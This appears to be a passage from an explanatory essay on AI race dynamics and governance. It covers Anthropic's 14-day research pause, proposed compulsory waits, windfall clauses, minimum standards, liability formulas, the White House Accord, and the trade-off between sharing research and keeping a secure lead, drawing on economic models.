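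Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something.

In its prospectus, Anthropic listed its safety measures as a risk to investors because they could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors did not seem worried, since the shares rose 7 or 8 percent on the morning of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Any real harm to the business will appear only if the next model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

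Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it could still use it for safety research. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly short. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

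Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would add roughly 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long, and the difference is a rough sign of how much competition reduces caution. Competition may not explain all of the difference, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and a long wait is easier to propose than to carry out. The 14-day wait is still more than Anthropic offered in June, when, according to Tech Trenches, it pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same.

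## Policies that change what being first is worth

Amodei asks for a law because a developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Laws and contracts can reduce racing by shrinking the reward for being first, by limiting how fast developers move regardless of the reward, or by making accidents more expensive. Some policies that governments and developers adopt for other reasons make leads longer or more valuable.

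### Sharing the prize

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI developer to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become enormous, on the scale of 1 percent of the world's output. That is now more than $1 trillion a year. The main purpose was to spread the benefits of AI, but the clause would also leave the winner of an AI race with less.

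If a policy makes the winner give away some of its gains, how much it weakens the race depends on who gets the money, because the incentive to race comes from the gap between first and second place. Giving $1 billion to charity shrinks the gap by $1 billion, while giving it to the runner-up shrinks the gap by $2 billion.

Gan doesn't study the clause, but his model gives a rough idea of how much it would have to take. In his main case, the winner's prize is half of the industry's final value. Cutting that share to a quarter would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. A clause that sent the money outside the industry would have to take two-thirds of the prize to cut the share that far. If the clause instead split the money equally among the three developers, taking half of the prize would be enough.

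The clause doesn't affect ordinary profits, though. A developer that earns a few billion extra dollars from having the best model falls far below the threshold. OpenAI once had a stricter limit that capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The other project could then use its lead to work on safety without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it.

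OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify for the help it has promised. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level and still competing. It might encourage a race to look close to AGI, since the first project to look close would also gain its rival's help.

### Easier switching and open research

Portability means customers can take their data to another provider. European law already gives people the right to a reusable copy of personal data they have provided. But a copy of the data doesn't remove every obstacle to switching. Choi and colleagues point out that changing AI agents can also disrupt software connected to the old one.

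Portability also has two opposite effects on the reward for being first, because it makes customers easier to win and easier to lose. In the earlier example, a developer with $65 billion in annual sales gained $875 million during a seven-week lead and $3.25 billion afterwards from customers who stayed. Suppose portability doubles the number of customers who come, but they all leave when a rival catches up. The developer then gains $1.75 billion instead of about $4.1 billion. Being first is worth less overall, but the developer has to win its customers again with every model.

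Sharing research also shrinks the reward for being first, so Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models. They also want academics to have more computing power and data, partly to make AI systems less alike. These aims can conflict if many developers build on the same open model, because similar systems make a race more likely in their theoretical model. The conflict looks minor in their perfect-test example, where making the systems completely alike raises the gain from getting ahead by 11 percent, while cutting the first mover's later share from 70 to 65 percent lowers it by a quarter.

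Qi also objects that a leader who expects a free rival model may release sooner to earn what it can before that model arrives. He doesn't calculate the size of this effect.

### Limits on speed

A minimum standard prevents a developer from gaining by releasing an unfinished system. In 2019, OpenAI gave the example of European rules requiring lead-free solder in electronics. A company that complied had little to fear from a competitor that didn't, because the competitor couldn't sell in Europe. In Qi's model, a standard set at the right quality completely removes the rush to release.

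The standard is hard to write. Qi notes that European bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical standards behind the AI Act, and that a vague standard may only delay releases. Developers can also release first in countries without the rule. A standard for public release doesn't cover models that a developer uses only in its own research. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants developers to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. He also wants a regulator that can ban a release.

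A common rule on research goes further and limits how fast capabilities advance, but it has to cover every developer to work well. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others only reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from applying the rule to all three.

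Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which generally forbids them to restrict output together. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debate whether such agreements need special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse. Gan thinks the law should distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but says his model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. A law that sets the limit itself would avoid most of this problem.

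### Does a compulsory wait make models worse?

Qi claims that a mandatory wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it would lower the model's quality. He assumes that development stops at the announcement, because the regulator needs a fixed version to examine, and that developers compete to announce first. Under these assumptions, they announce earlier by the full length of the wait, so the model is released on the same day as it would have been without the wait, but after less development.

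The table applies a three-month wait to the earlier example from Qi's model in which the first mover keeps 55 percent of the market. Dates are in years from the start of development.

| | Announced | Released | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory wait | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Development stops: Qi's result | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Development stops: his payoff formula | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
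| Development continues: Qi's result | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Qi's result doesn't seem to follow from his own payoff formula. The wait delays the leader's income and the follower's income by the same three months, so it multiplies both by

e^(−0.25 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

Setting the two payoffs equal gives the date of the first announcement, and this factor cancels out of that equation. The date stays at 0.75 years, so the public gets the same model three months later. Whether the wait makes anyone safer depends on what the regulator does with the time.

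Qi accepts that a wait would improve quality if developers could keep working on the model. But the wait would work only if a regulator also rejected unfinished models. Otherwise developers could announce three months early, keep working, and release on the original date.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applies to research rather than sales, so it is closer to a speed limit.

### The White House Accord

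On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

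Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and one page long. The accord sets no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

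Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't address speed, so a developer that signs it still gains as much from arriving earlier. Safer technology can even encourage developers to go faster. In his model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept to the same speed. But they would speed up, raising the share of their computing used for research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

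Even so, the accord could reduce risk. An auditor who catches a dangerous AI system before its release prevents harm even if everyone keeps racing. Gan says his model can't be used to judge how well the audits will work. Auditors who already have access to each company could also help enforce a later speed limit, since companies are more willing to stop when they can see that their rivals have stopped.

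### Liability for accidents

Liability makes a developer pay for some of the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues work out how much it should pay if it has no competitors. Let the developer's profit from a safe system be 1, the benefit to customers C, and the total damage from an unsafe system D. The right liability is

L = D / (1 + C)

Suppose the damage is 10, the developer's profit is 1, and customers gain as much as the developer, so C is 1. The developer receives half of the total benefit, so it should pay for half of the damage, or 5. It then weighs a profit of 1 against a cost of 5, the same ratio as society's benefit of 2 against damage of 10. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would be too cautious, because it would still receive only half of the benefit.

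The formula also works for two companies that decide together, but it doesn't stop them from competing. In the earlier example with a perfect test, the companies faced the same liability of 5, and both released early if the first mover could later keep 85 percent of the market.

Higher liability could stop this race. In the example, if liability were above about 6.5, each company would wait regardless of what its rival did. But at that level, a company with no rival would also hold back a system with a 15 percent chance of being unsafe, even though society would prefer to have it immediately. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the first-mover advantage as well, and regulating risky releases directly if that isn't enough.

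Liability also stops working when a company can't pay, because once it is bankrupt, further damage costs its owners nothing. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage, the developer would owe $5 trillion under the formula with C at 1, more than three times the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2026.

### Policies that lengthen leads

Other policies make catching up harder, usually for good reasons that have little to do with racing:

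- **Secrecy** keeps dangerous methods from criminals and hostile governments, and helps a developer earn back what it spent on research. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make them harder to steal.
- **Bans on distillation** also protect research spending, and can prevent rivals from copying a model's abilities without its safeguards.
- **Export controls** serve national security. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to limit their military use and protect its own technological lead.
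- **Exclusive compute contracts** guarantee a developer's supply and give the cloud company a reason to build data centres. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025.

A policy's effect on racing depends on which rivals it holds back. Export controls might put Chinese developers another six months behind, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be weeks apart and have the same reasons to race one another. An exclusive compute contract can hold back one of those close rivals.

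A longer lead gives the leader more room to be careful, but it may also make leading more valuable. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25 gave a safety level of 0.8. If a policy doubles the lead, the leader can choose complete safety. If it also doubles enmity, the safety level stays at 0.8. Before anyone is ahead, the promise of a well-protected lead also gives everyone a stronger incentive to race.

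### Sharing or a secure lead

The best argument for wide sharing is that it removes the prize developers are racing for. It also lets outsiders find flaws and prevents one company or country from controlling the technology. But sharing reduces investment in research if rivals can copy the results too cheaply, and it gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. If each group with access has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 1 percent with one group and about 39 percent with fifty. Nobody can take back published weights if too many groups turn out to have access.

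The best argument for a secure lead is that it gives developers time for safety. Gan considers a shared rule that can delay the most advanced AI by up to 12 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. American developers with a 12-month lead over the rest of the world could accept that delay without falling behind, if they agreed to use the whole lead for it. A single company with the same lead might also use it for safety, but it might use it to get further ahead, and nobody could easily stop it.

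Developers could share their safety research while keeping their capability research private. This would spread better safeguards without giving away their whole lead. But the two kinds of research overlap. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

Another compromise is to share capability research only among developers that obey the same speed limit. This would weaken the race between them while preserving their lead over everyone else. But Gan notes that publishing only within one country would also require limits on foreign access, and a secret is harder to keep when more companies know it.
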